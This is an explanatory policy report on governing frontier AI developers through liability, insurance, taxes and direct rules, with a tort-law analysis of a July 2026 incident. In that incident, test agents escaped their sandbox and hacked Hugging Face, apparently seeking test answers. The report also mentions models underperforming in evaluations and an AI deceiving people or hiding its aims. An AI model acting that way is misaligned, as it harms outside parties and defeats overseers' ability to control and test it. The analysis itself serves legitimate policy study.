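# Governing frontier AI developers through liability, insurance, contracts and minimum safety spending

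## Frontier AI developers and the legal tools that could govern them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer expert questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the legal tools that could govern such companies are older than AI. Courts order those who cause harm to pay for it, insurers price risk, governments license private inspectors, and company law determines who inside a firm may make decisions. A newer proposal would require developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety. These tools all aim to make a company bear the cost of the risks it creates.

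### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in later refinement is therefore a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

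Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have stricter duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the frontier developers subject to Californian and European rules. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

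California's compute test is a rough measure of what a model can do, and its revenue test is a rough measure of what a company can afford. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold only $50 million of services can be a frontier developer without being a large one, while a small laboratory inside a rich conglomerate counts as large from the day it begins training a frontier model. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' objections. The compute test can miss some improvements in performance, because developers can now improve a model by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

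The law also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

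### Why such a company may spend too little on safety

Outsiders bear part of the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a typical market failure: developing the product costs less than its total cost to society, and the company considers only its own part. In a hypothetical case, a developer can delay a release for two months to finish its tests, at a cost of $40 million. The tests would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing expected harm by $100 million, so the delay is worth it for society. But if the developer would pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion, the delay saves it only $20 million in expected losses. That is less than the $40 million cost, so it releases the model at once.

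Rivals gain when a company slows down. Suppose a new law made the developer pay the full $10 billion. The delay would then save it $100 million, and the company should wait. But if waiting also shifts $70 million of profit to a competitor, the company's private cost rises to $110 million and it releases the model anyway. The $70 million isn't a cost to society, because the competitor gains what the company loses.

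*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the stake of all three, but reaching more capable AI earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring.

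The figures are illustrations, so the direction of the contest's effect is more believable than its size. Gan borrowed the 18 months, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose the speed he had assumed, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other forces in the model don't explain. By his averaged calculation, it accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

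Some behavioural evidence also supports this. Participants in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more readily when they were losing, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is very different from decision-making at a company, but developers themselves have voiced the same worry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

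Outsiders cannot see a developer's precautions, because much of what the company knows about its data, training problems and internal test results stays private. They also cannot easily repeat the work, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A buyer who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has no reason to pay the careful one more. In the invented case, an extra $20 million from customers who valued the tests would have made waiting the better choice again ($120 million of benefit against $110 million of cost), but those customers would need some way to check that the tests had taken place.

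Safety knowledge also benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such research "essentially a public good" because the discoverer bears a large upfront cost, while every rival can use a method for controlling an unreliable agent once it is known. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and his article favours an insurance mandate, but this part of his argument is standard economics. Safety spending can also benefit a developer's customers without the developer recovering its full value. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies one AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier's safety training helps all of them, but because it has to bargain with each over fees, it may not recover the training's full value and may invest too little. Tsoy's model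 covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophes.

Still, the market sometimes rewards safety. An AI model that invents facts is hard to sell to a bank, and Trout expects competition to produce considerable investment in preventing frequent faults that customers notice. In Tsoy's model, competing businesses that use an AI system generally invest more in its safety than would maximise their joint profit. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that a risky release can damage a company's reputation, perhaps enough to outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry. The argument that developers underinvest in safety is therefore strongest for rare, severe accidents that mostly hurt third parties.

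There is little direct evidence even there. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said safety research deserved more or much more priority. When the examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions, the total did not change, but fewer respondents chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey measured opinions about priorities, though, not actual spending. According to the first *International AI Safety Report*, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking as of January 2025.

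### Technical standards and institutional tools

A technical standard sets tests that a model must pass. It might, for example, require the model to refuse 99.9 percent of requests for help with a nerve agent, or to fail to copy itself out of a sealed test environment. Liability, insurance, contracts, private evaluators, company rules and spending minimums apply instead to the people and companies around the model. They determine who pays when something goes wrong, who checks the developer's work, who can stop a release, and how much money and effort go into safety.

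These institutional tools attract interest partly because good technical standards are hard to write. Bengio and colleagues report that many tests fail to measure the ability they claim to, that results before release predict real-world behaviour poorly, and that models can underperform during an evaluation. Capabilities also improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, but a rule about who pays for an accident does not go out of date when a new model is released. SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own risk thresholds instead of setting a pass mark. They publish these thresholds and must then keep to them. The bill's drafters had also planned to require independent audits from 2030, but removed that requirement before it passed.

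Institutional tools still need some technical standards. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and an insurer needs some measure of danger before it can set a price. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an objection from Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, that lawmakers would first have to define what an AI audit measures. Liability depends less on a test agreed in advance, because a court looks at an accident that has already happened, but a court deciding whether a developer was careless still needs some standard to compare its conduct with.

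### The legal vocabulary

Tort law lets someone who is harmed sue whoever caused the harm, even if the two had no contract. If an AI agent that a developer is testing gets onto the internet and wipes a hospital's records, the hospital can bring a tort claim against the developer even if it was never a customer.

Many tort claims rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which the injured party has to prove. The hospital might win by showing that a careful developer would have cut the test machine off from the internet. Under strict liability, the hospital would win even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution, much as a firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's broken wall however carefully it worked. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products, as when a power saw sold without a guard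 cuts its owner's hand. Trout finds that liability matters less when the victim is a customer, who can take their money elsewhere, than when the victim, like the hospital, is not.

Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, such as the $3 million the hospital spends rebuilding its records. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. A court might award another $9 million if managers had known about the flaw and hidden it. A defendant can pay either kind only up to the value of what it owns. A developer with $5 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

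Insurance shifts a possible loss to another company in return for a regular payment, the premium. An insurer might charge a developer $500,000 a year and agree to pay up to $50 million of any damages. Insurance can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, a fully insured developer may cancel a $1 million security upgrade because the insurer would pay for a break-in. Insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging careless firms more, and inspecting firms or refusing to cover them. Insurance makes an industry safer only when these measures reduce risk more than moral hazard raises it, and Trout's article is largely an attempt to identify when they do.

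Rules can apply before harm, such as a duty to pass an inspection before releasing a model, or after it, such as an order to compensate the victim. Liability applies after harm, but it can change a company's conduct years earlier if the company expects to be sued and lose. AI companies have less reason to expect this because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. Rules that apply before harm don't depend on proving who caused it, but regulators can demand too much or too little. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

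### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects new federal work on cybersecurity, partly because of recent breaches by AI agents. Two of the pending bills it describes would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. But by early December Congress had passed no frontier AI statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, was still under revision (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Its Democratic co-author wants stricter state laws to remain in force if it passes (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and her Republican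 co-author had not agreed to her changes. The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress under a Republican president, and two of the three panelists Keith heard on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

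People who design or assess rules for these companies first have to choose between liability, taxes, insurance and direct rules, then work out what an injured party can already recover by suing under existing law. If existing law is inadequate for catastrophic risks, strict liability and punitive damages are the obvious ways to strengthen it. Both raise the problem of developers that cannot pay, which compulsory insurance or proof of funds might solve. The next tools to consider are contracts and voluntary commitments, then licensed private evaluators, then regulation aimed at the company instead of the model. Minimum safety spending requires measuring what developers spend now, writing the rule, and finding out whether spending floors change behaviour. The final task is to judge what each tool can and cannot do.

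## Choosing between liability, taxes, insurance and direct rules

Governments can make a frontier developer bear the cost of its risks by letting victims sue, taxing the developer in advance, requiring it to carry insurance, or telling it which precautions to take. Economists compared these tools for oil spills, pollution and other accidents long before anyone applied them to AI. A common starting point is a test by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

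### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm it causes, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more than any regulator about their own models, which favours liability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, said most of the expertise is inside the leading laboratories and government would struggle to match it. But governments can know things that developers don't. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned that a terrorist group is trying to make a pathogen. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*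 (Shavell, 1983) showed that regulation can correct for this sort of gap in developers' knowledge, because companies that underestimate a danger take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm.

Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the accident. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. For much larger accidents, the ability-to-pay condition favours regulation, because a safety rule can prevent an accident whether or not the company could have paid for it.

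The chance of escaping a lawsuit varies just as much. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* describes AI harms as often systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and some are only risks of future harm, which courts handle badly. Weil expects many AI harms to be easier to trace than those from pollution, because a particular system will have injured a particular person. Each view fits some harms. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had an obvious victim and an identifiable developer, while widespread AI-written election propaganda would have neither.

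Developers can also escape liability when harm crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI supply chains make such harm increasingly likely and liability limited to one territory increasingly inadequate. A victim may win in court and still collect nothing if the developer keeps its assets abroad. National safety rules have a similar weakness because a foreign developer can also be beyond the regulator's reach.

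Running costs are a slight reason to prefer liability for ordinary accidents. Lawsuits are expensive, but most of the expense arises only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. With only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, though, regulation would cost little compared with the harm from a catastrophe, so running costs should rarely decide the choice.

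Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave typical accidents to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI creates risks that resemble both, such as an agent wiping a company's files and a model helping someone start a pandemic.

Shavell's mathematical model shows why a government might use both tools. Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, and an accident would cause harm *h*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises. Society does best when the company minimises the total of precautions and expected harm:

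*x + p(x) × h*

Under liability, however, the company considers only what it expects to pay. If victims sue with probability *q* and the company has assets *y*, it minimises:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The company takes too little care if *q* is less than 1 or if its assets are less than the harm. A regulator avoids that problem but can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

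When companies face both liability and regulation, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If lawsuits are very unlikely, or companies' assets are very small compared with the harm they could cause, liability adds nothing to regulation. The model assumes that every company obeys the standard, which makes regulation look better than it would be in practice. It also leaves out competition, so it can't show how liability or regulation would affect a race between developers.

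### Weil's case for liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI and that other tools should fill the gaps. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had proposed that tort law fill gaps until the government introduced proper regulation.

His argument starts with the harm developers impose on outsiders. Liability makes the developer pay for that harm and leaves the developer to find the cheapest way to avoid it. A regulator would have to estimate the size of the risk, work out which precautions reduce it, and decide whether they are worth the cost. Under strict liability, a court has to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. A developer that expects to pay might take a precaution that no regulator thought to require, such as waiting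 six months for better tools to examine its model.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer that follows established safety practices has met its duty and gains little by inventing better ones, whereas under strict liability any invention that prevents accidents saves it money. But the saving may be too small to pay for research that every competitor can copy. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that liability alone can't solve that problem.

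Critics object that compensation comes too late after a catastrophe. Weil replies that developers respond to the expectation of liability, but this applies only to harm they would actually have to pay for. To deter larger disasters, he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He concedes that this would fail if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents did little to prevent large ones.

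Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but one of his own examples suggests how the first could arise. In it, an AI system deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, and their injuries expose its behaviour. Weil notes that the harm could have been far greater if the system had hidden its aims until it had a bigger opportunity. The developer of a system that did so might never face the early, affordable lawsuit that his proposal depends on.

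Courts are also slow and may take years to settle how old doctrines apply to AI. Weil proposes that legislatures write the liability rules in advance, so that companies know what to expect before the first case ends. This is a good answer to the delay, but it makes liability depend on the same legislatures that would have to pass direct regulation. Victims would still have to wait for their money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault schemes, which compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme would do little for deterrence if careful and careless developers paid the same amount into it.

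The dispute over innovation is harder to settle. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all developed with limited exposure to lawsuits. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) describes a similar argument by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The historical examples are limited evidence because vaccines and rockets, though legally protected, needed government approval before use. They don't show what happens when an industry faces neither lawsuits nor regulators.

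Weil argues that properly applied strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. If AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, he would rather subsidise those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm. He told the AXRP podcast that juries needn't estimate risk precisely, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give a reason to doubt this. In their theory, court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and this uncertainty discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. Awards that are right on average could therefore still deter useful work, especially at a small company that one mistaken verdict would ruin. They propose setting safety standards in advance and reducing the penalties for companies that comply, or sometimes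 removing their liability. Weil instead wants regulations to leave the right to sue intact. The choice depends on whether regulators or courts are likely to make worse mistakes. For frontier AI, a standard that removed liability would be dangerous if regulators had overlooked an important risk, so reduced penalties are easier to defend than full immunity.

Liability also has little effect on a developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models gain dangerous capabilities. The developer would then have to convince a more cautious insurer to cover the model before releasing it. But insurance doesn't replace liability, because a company that nobody can sue has no damages to insure against. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance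 probably won't work without liability.

### Taxes on risk

A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the harm its activity is expected to cause others. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. Each tonne emitted at a given time does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure the tonnes and charge a fixed price for each. Lawsuits would work badly because no victim could trace a flood or drought to one company's emissions.

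Pollution can be taxed by the tonne, but AI risk has no equivalent unit. A government could tax the computing power used for training, but two models trained with the same amount may pose very different risks. One developer might have tested its model for months and the other for a day. Weil told the AXRP podcast that the tax should fall on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and not on AI in general. That would require a way to measure misalignment before the model did any harm.

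Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, analyzes a tax that ignores precautions. His example is an oil tanker whose owner pays tax on the amount of oil it carries. The tax reduces the number of shipments, but in the model the owner takes no precautions, such as training the crew or hiring a pilot boat, because they wouldn't lower the bill. Liability does encourage precautions, and the government can measure the oil spill after it happens instead of estimating the danger beforehand.

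Taxes have advantages too. A company owes the tax even if victims can't trace the harm to it, and it may be able to afford a yearly tax even if it could never pay for the disaster. Shavell therefore suggests that taxes may fit air and water pollution, while liability fits most accidents. He finds that a government using both should apply liability in full and use the tax only for harm that victims would never sue over.

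*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models developers who hold different beliefs about risk, which the regulator can't observe. In this model, a two-stage rule produces the best outcome and a Pigouvian tax doesn't. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. This depends on the trial revealing the risk, which is doubtful for AI systems that may perform differently when tested.

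Every other tool also requires some estimate of risk. A regulator needs one to decide how strict to be, and a jury would need one to set punitive damages for a near miss. But the jury can see how the system failed, whereas a tax office would have to set its rate before anything had gone wrong. Weil points out that if the government could measure the danger accurately enough to set the tax, it might simply decide whether to allow the release.

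### Subsidies and licences

Subsidies suit safety research whose benefits spread to competitors. A government can pay for the research directly, offer tax credits, or award a prize for a method that works. Taxpayers bear the cost, whereas a minimum spending rule would make developers fund safety work. Research subsidies also give developers no reason to delay a dangerous release.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model. This can prevent harm that no company could pay for, but only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Weil suggests combining licences with insurance. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover, and the developer could release the model if an insurer offered that cover at an affordable price.

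### A $40 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. Expected harm falls from $150 million to $50 million a year, so society is $60 million a year better off after subtracting the cost of the safeguard. Assume also that all the harm falls on outsiders, that the developer is rich enough to compensate them in full, and that it buys the safeguard only if doing so saves it money or the law requires it.

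| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---:|---|
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, always paid in full | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but only 30% of claims succeed | $30 million | No |
| Tax based on computing power | $0 | No |
| Tax based on the true risk | $100 million | Yes |
| Rule by a regulator who underestimates the risk | $0 | No, because the rule doesn't require it |
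| Rule by a regulator who overestimates the risk | $0 | Yes, because the rule requires it |

In this example, liability makes the safeguard worth buying only if more than 40 percent of claims succeed, because the developer's expected saving must exceed the safeguard's $40 million cost. Courts could try to compensate for failed claims by increasing successful awards, but at a 30 percent success rate the award would have to rise to about $167 billion, which could exceed the developer's assets. At that success rate, the government could instead cover the shortfall with a subsidy of slightly more than $10 million. Without any liability, it would have to pay the full $40 million.

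Insurance leads the developer to the same decisions if the insurer charges the expected cost of claims and can check that the safeguard is in place. Under full liability, installing the safeguard cuts the premium from $150 million to $50 million, and the developer installs it. If only 30 percent of claims succeed, the premium would fall only from $45 million to $15 million, so the developer does not install it.

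A $150 million tax based on computing power equals the expected harm without the safeguard, but installing the safeguard doesn't lower the tax. The tax can also close a business worth keeping. A developer that earns $120 million a year before these costs could pay for the safeguard and the remaining expected harm and have $30 million left, but it would shut down to avoid the tax. A tax based on the true risk would solve both problems, but the tax office would need to know that the yearly risk of an accident is 0.3 percent without the safeguard and 0.1 percent with it. It couldn't learn this from experience, because a 0.3 percent yearly risk produces one accident every 333 years on average. If it believed that the safeguard reduced the risk only to 0.25 percent, it would cut the tax by $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

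The regulator faces the same uncertainty. A regulator who thinks the risk is 30 percent of its true size expects the safeguard to save only $30 million and doesn't require it. One who thinks the risk is three times its true size requires it, along with a second safeguard that costs $60 million and halves the remaining risk. This regulator expects the second safeguard to save $75 million, but it saves only $25 million, which is $35 million less than it costs. Society still gains $25 million from the two safeguards together.

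The table leaves out business lost to rivals. If that loss exceeded $60 million a year, the developer would refuse the safeguard even under full liability. A rule that bound every competitor could prevent much of the loss.

### Matching the tool to the harm

The example assumes the developer can pay $50 billion, which is realistic only for the richest developers. For a smaller company, the same accident belongs in the last row of the table below.

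| Kind of harm | Example | Most suitable tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | An agent deletes a shop's customer records | Liability, with a no-fault scheme for claims too small to take to court | Many victims never claim |
| Rare and payable | An agent shuts down a hospital network | Strict liability backed by insurance | Victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm |
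| Unpayable | A model helps someone start a pandemic | Direct rules before release, supported by subsidies for safety research and liability for near misses | Regulators may misjudge the risk |

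## Suing a developer under existing law

Anyone in the United States injured by an AI system can already sue its developer, because tort law covers every industry unless a legislature exempts it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that no US law exempts software in general. It is uncertain how courts will apply rules developed for cars and dynamite to AI models. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (RAND, 2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, examines those rules, and barnoldlaw's blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reprints its key findings. The RAND study concludes that developers who neglect rigorous safety practices face considerable liability. But each state has its own tort law, so courts in different states may answer the same question differently.

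### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to the broadcaster KQED, it had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents got from the isolated test environment to an outside computer, and from there into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents had used two flaws in the software that processes data sets. The agents opened five customer data sets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models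 or data. OpenAI later said that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The negligence claim it could have brought is still the clearest example of what a victim has to prove.

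### Proving negligence

The claimant must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the claimant's loss. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened without the breach (factual cause) and that the risk of that kind of loss was what made the conduct careless (proximate cause).

Duty is usually the easiest step. A developer must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. Lawfare explains that developers owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. The duty is narrower for emotional and reputational harm, and purely financial losses are hard to recover. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses claim income they lost because of a gas leak that hadn't damaged their property. Hugging Face would therefore argue that the agents damaged its servers, because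 its claim could fail immediately if a court treated the clean-up bill as a purely financial loss.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the developer's duty to economic and emotional injury when a model acts much as a person committing a serious wrong would. Entering a company's servers with stolen credentials easily meets that description.

Courts often decide whether a developer breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose better isolation would have cost OpenAI $2 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. If such break-ins cause $100 million of harm on average, the isolation would have prevented $4 million of expected harm, so omitting it was careless. The comparison includes harm the agents might have done to anyone, but Hugging Face could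 recover only its own loss, even if the same carelessness might have shut down a hospital.

Courts also look at what other companies do. RAND finds that if most developers take a precaution, a court will usually regard omitting it as strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI has said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models in July. These disclosures help OpenAI if they show that its precautions were normal, but they also suggest that the danger was well known. A company can still be negligent when it follows common practice. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugboats had them at the time.

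Part of the dispute would be about the reduced safeguards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, alleges that the company switched off the filters that restrict dangerous hacking and then failed to supervise the agents closely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Switching off the filters may have been reasonable, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But doing so left the sandbox and the human supervisors as the main protection, so a jury could expect OpenAI to take more care over both.

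Hugging Face would need OpenAI's internal records to prove much of this. Ramakrishnan would make proof easier by borrowing a rule from product liability. The claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

To prove factual cause, Hugging Face would have to show that a better sandbox or closer monitoring would have prevented its loss. Its reconstruction of the attack is unusually good evidence. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, so an alarm that stopped them within an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage. Victims of other AI harms will find factual cause much harder to prove. For example, if a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to make a poison, the developer can argue that the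 terrorist could have found the same instructions in a library book.

Proximate cause depends largely on foreseeability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had called the attack unprecedented. A court could accept both descriptions, because the claimant usually has to show only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and an unauthorised break-in is the most obvious danger of testing hacking agents. Bonta also cites an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government health statistics portal in June (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). That incident strengthens the case if OpenAI knew about it before the July test, or would have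 known with proper monitoring.

OpenAI could argue that flaws in Hugging Face's software caused part of the loss. California juries can divide responsibility, so if a jury assigned 20 percent of a $3 million loss to Hugging Face, the award would fall to $2.4 million. OpenAI could not avoid liability by blaming its agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Developers can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

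### When someone else misuses the model

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal had, OpenAI could have argued that the criminal alone was responsible. Most American courts would reject that argument if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. But RAND found that some courts require the misuse to be especially foreseeable, and some may refuse to hold the developer liable even then. States already disagree about liability for enabling gun misuse, and they may disagree about AI too.

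Developers' own warnings can count against them. If a company publishes a report on how terrorists might use its model, it will struggle to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen an attack. But many of the dangers developers warn about have never materialised, which could persuade a court that they were too remote.

Several pending cases raise this issue. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). In another, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*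 (2026). Foreseeability may be easier to prove in the Canadian case than in one about an unknown criminal, because the claim concerns what OpenAI did with information it allegedly had about a particular user.

### Product liability

Most suits over chatbots include product liability claims, which don't always require proof that the manufacturer was careless. They usually claim negligence too. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence for the same two faults.

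Before applying product liability law, courts have to decide whether an AI model is a product. That law developed for physical goods, and courts have traditionally treated services and the ideas in books differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, a parent could bring a product liability claim because an app failed to check users' ages.

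Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and courts often compare it with a safer design that the manufacturer could have used. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The consumer expectations test is difficult to apply to a new AI model if users have no settled expectations of it. The risk-utility test is also difficult to apply because one model may write software, discuss medicine and comfort lonely people. Retraining it to be more cautious about medicine might make it less useful to doctors.

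A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. A chatbot maker might meet this duty by warning users that its answers can be wrong, but that can't protect people who never use the product. A warning in OpenAI's terms, for example, would not have alerted Hugging Face before the agents arrived.

Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had not released. According to Ramakrishnan, the activities that product liability covers poorly include internal use, open-source release and the storage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that never sells its most dangerous model may still face a negligence claim if the model escapes or someone steals it.

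### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI resembles these activities.

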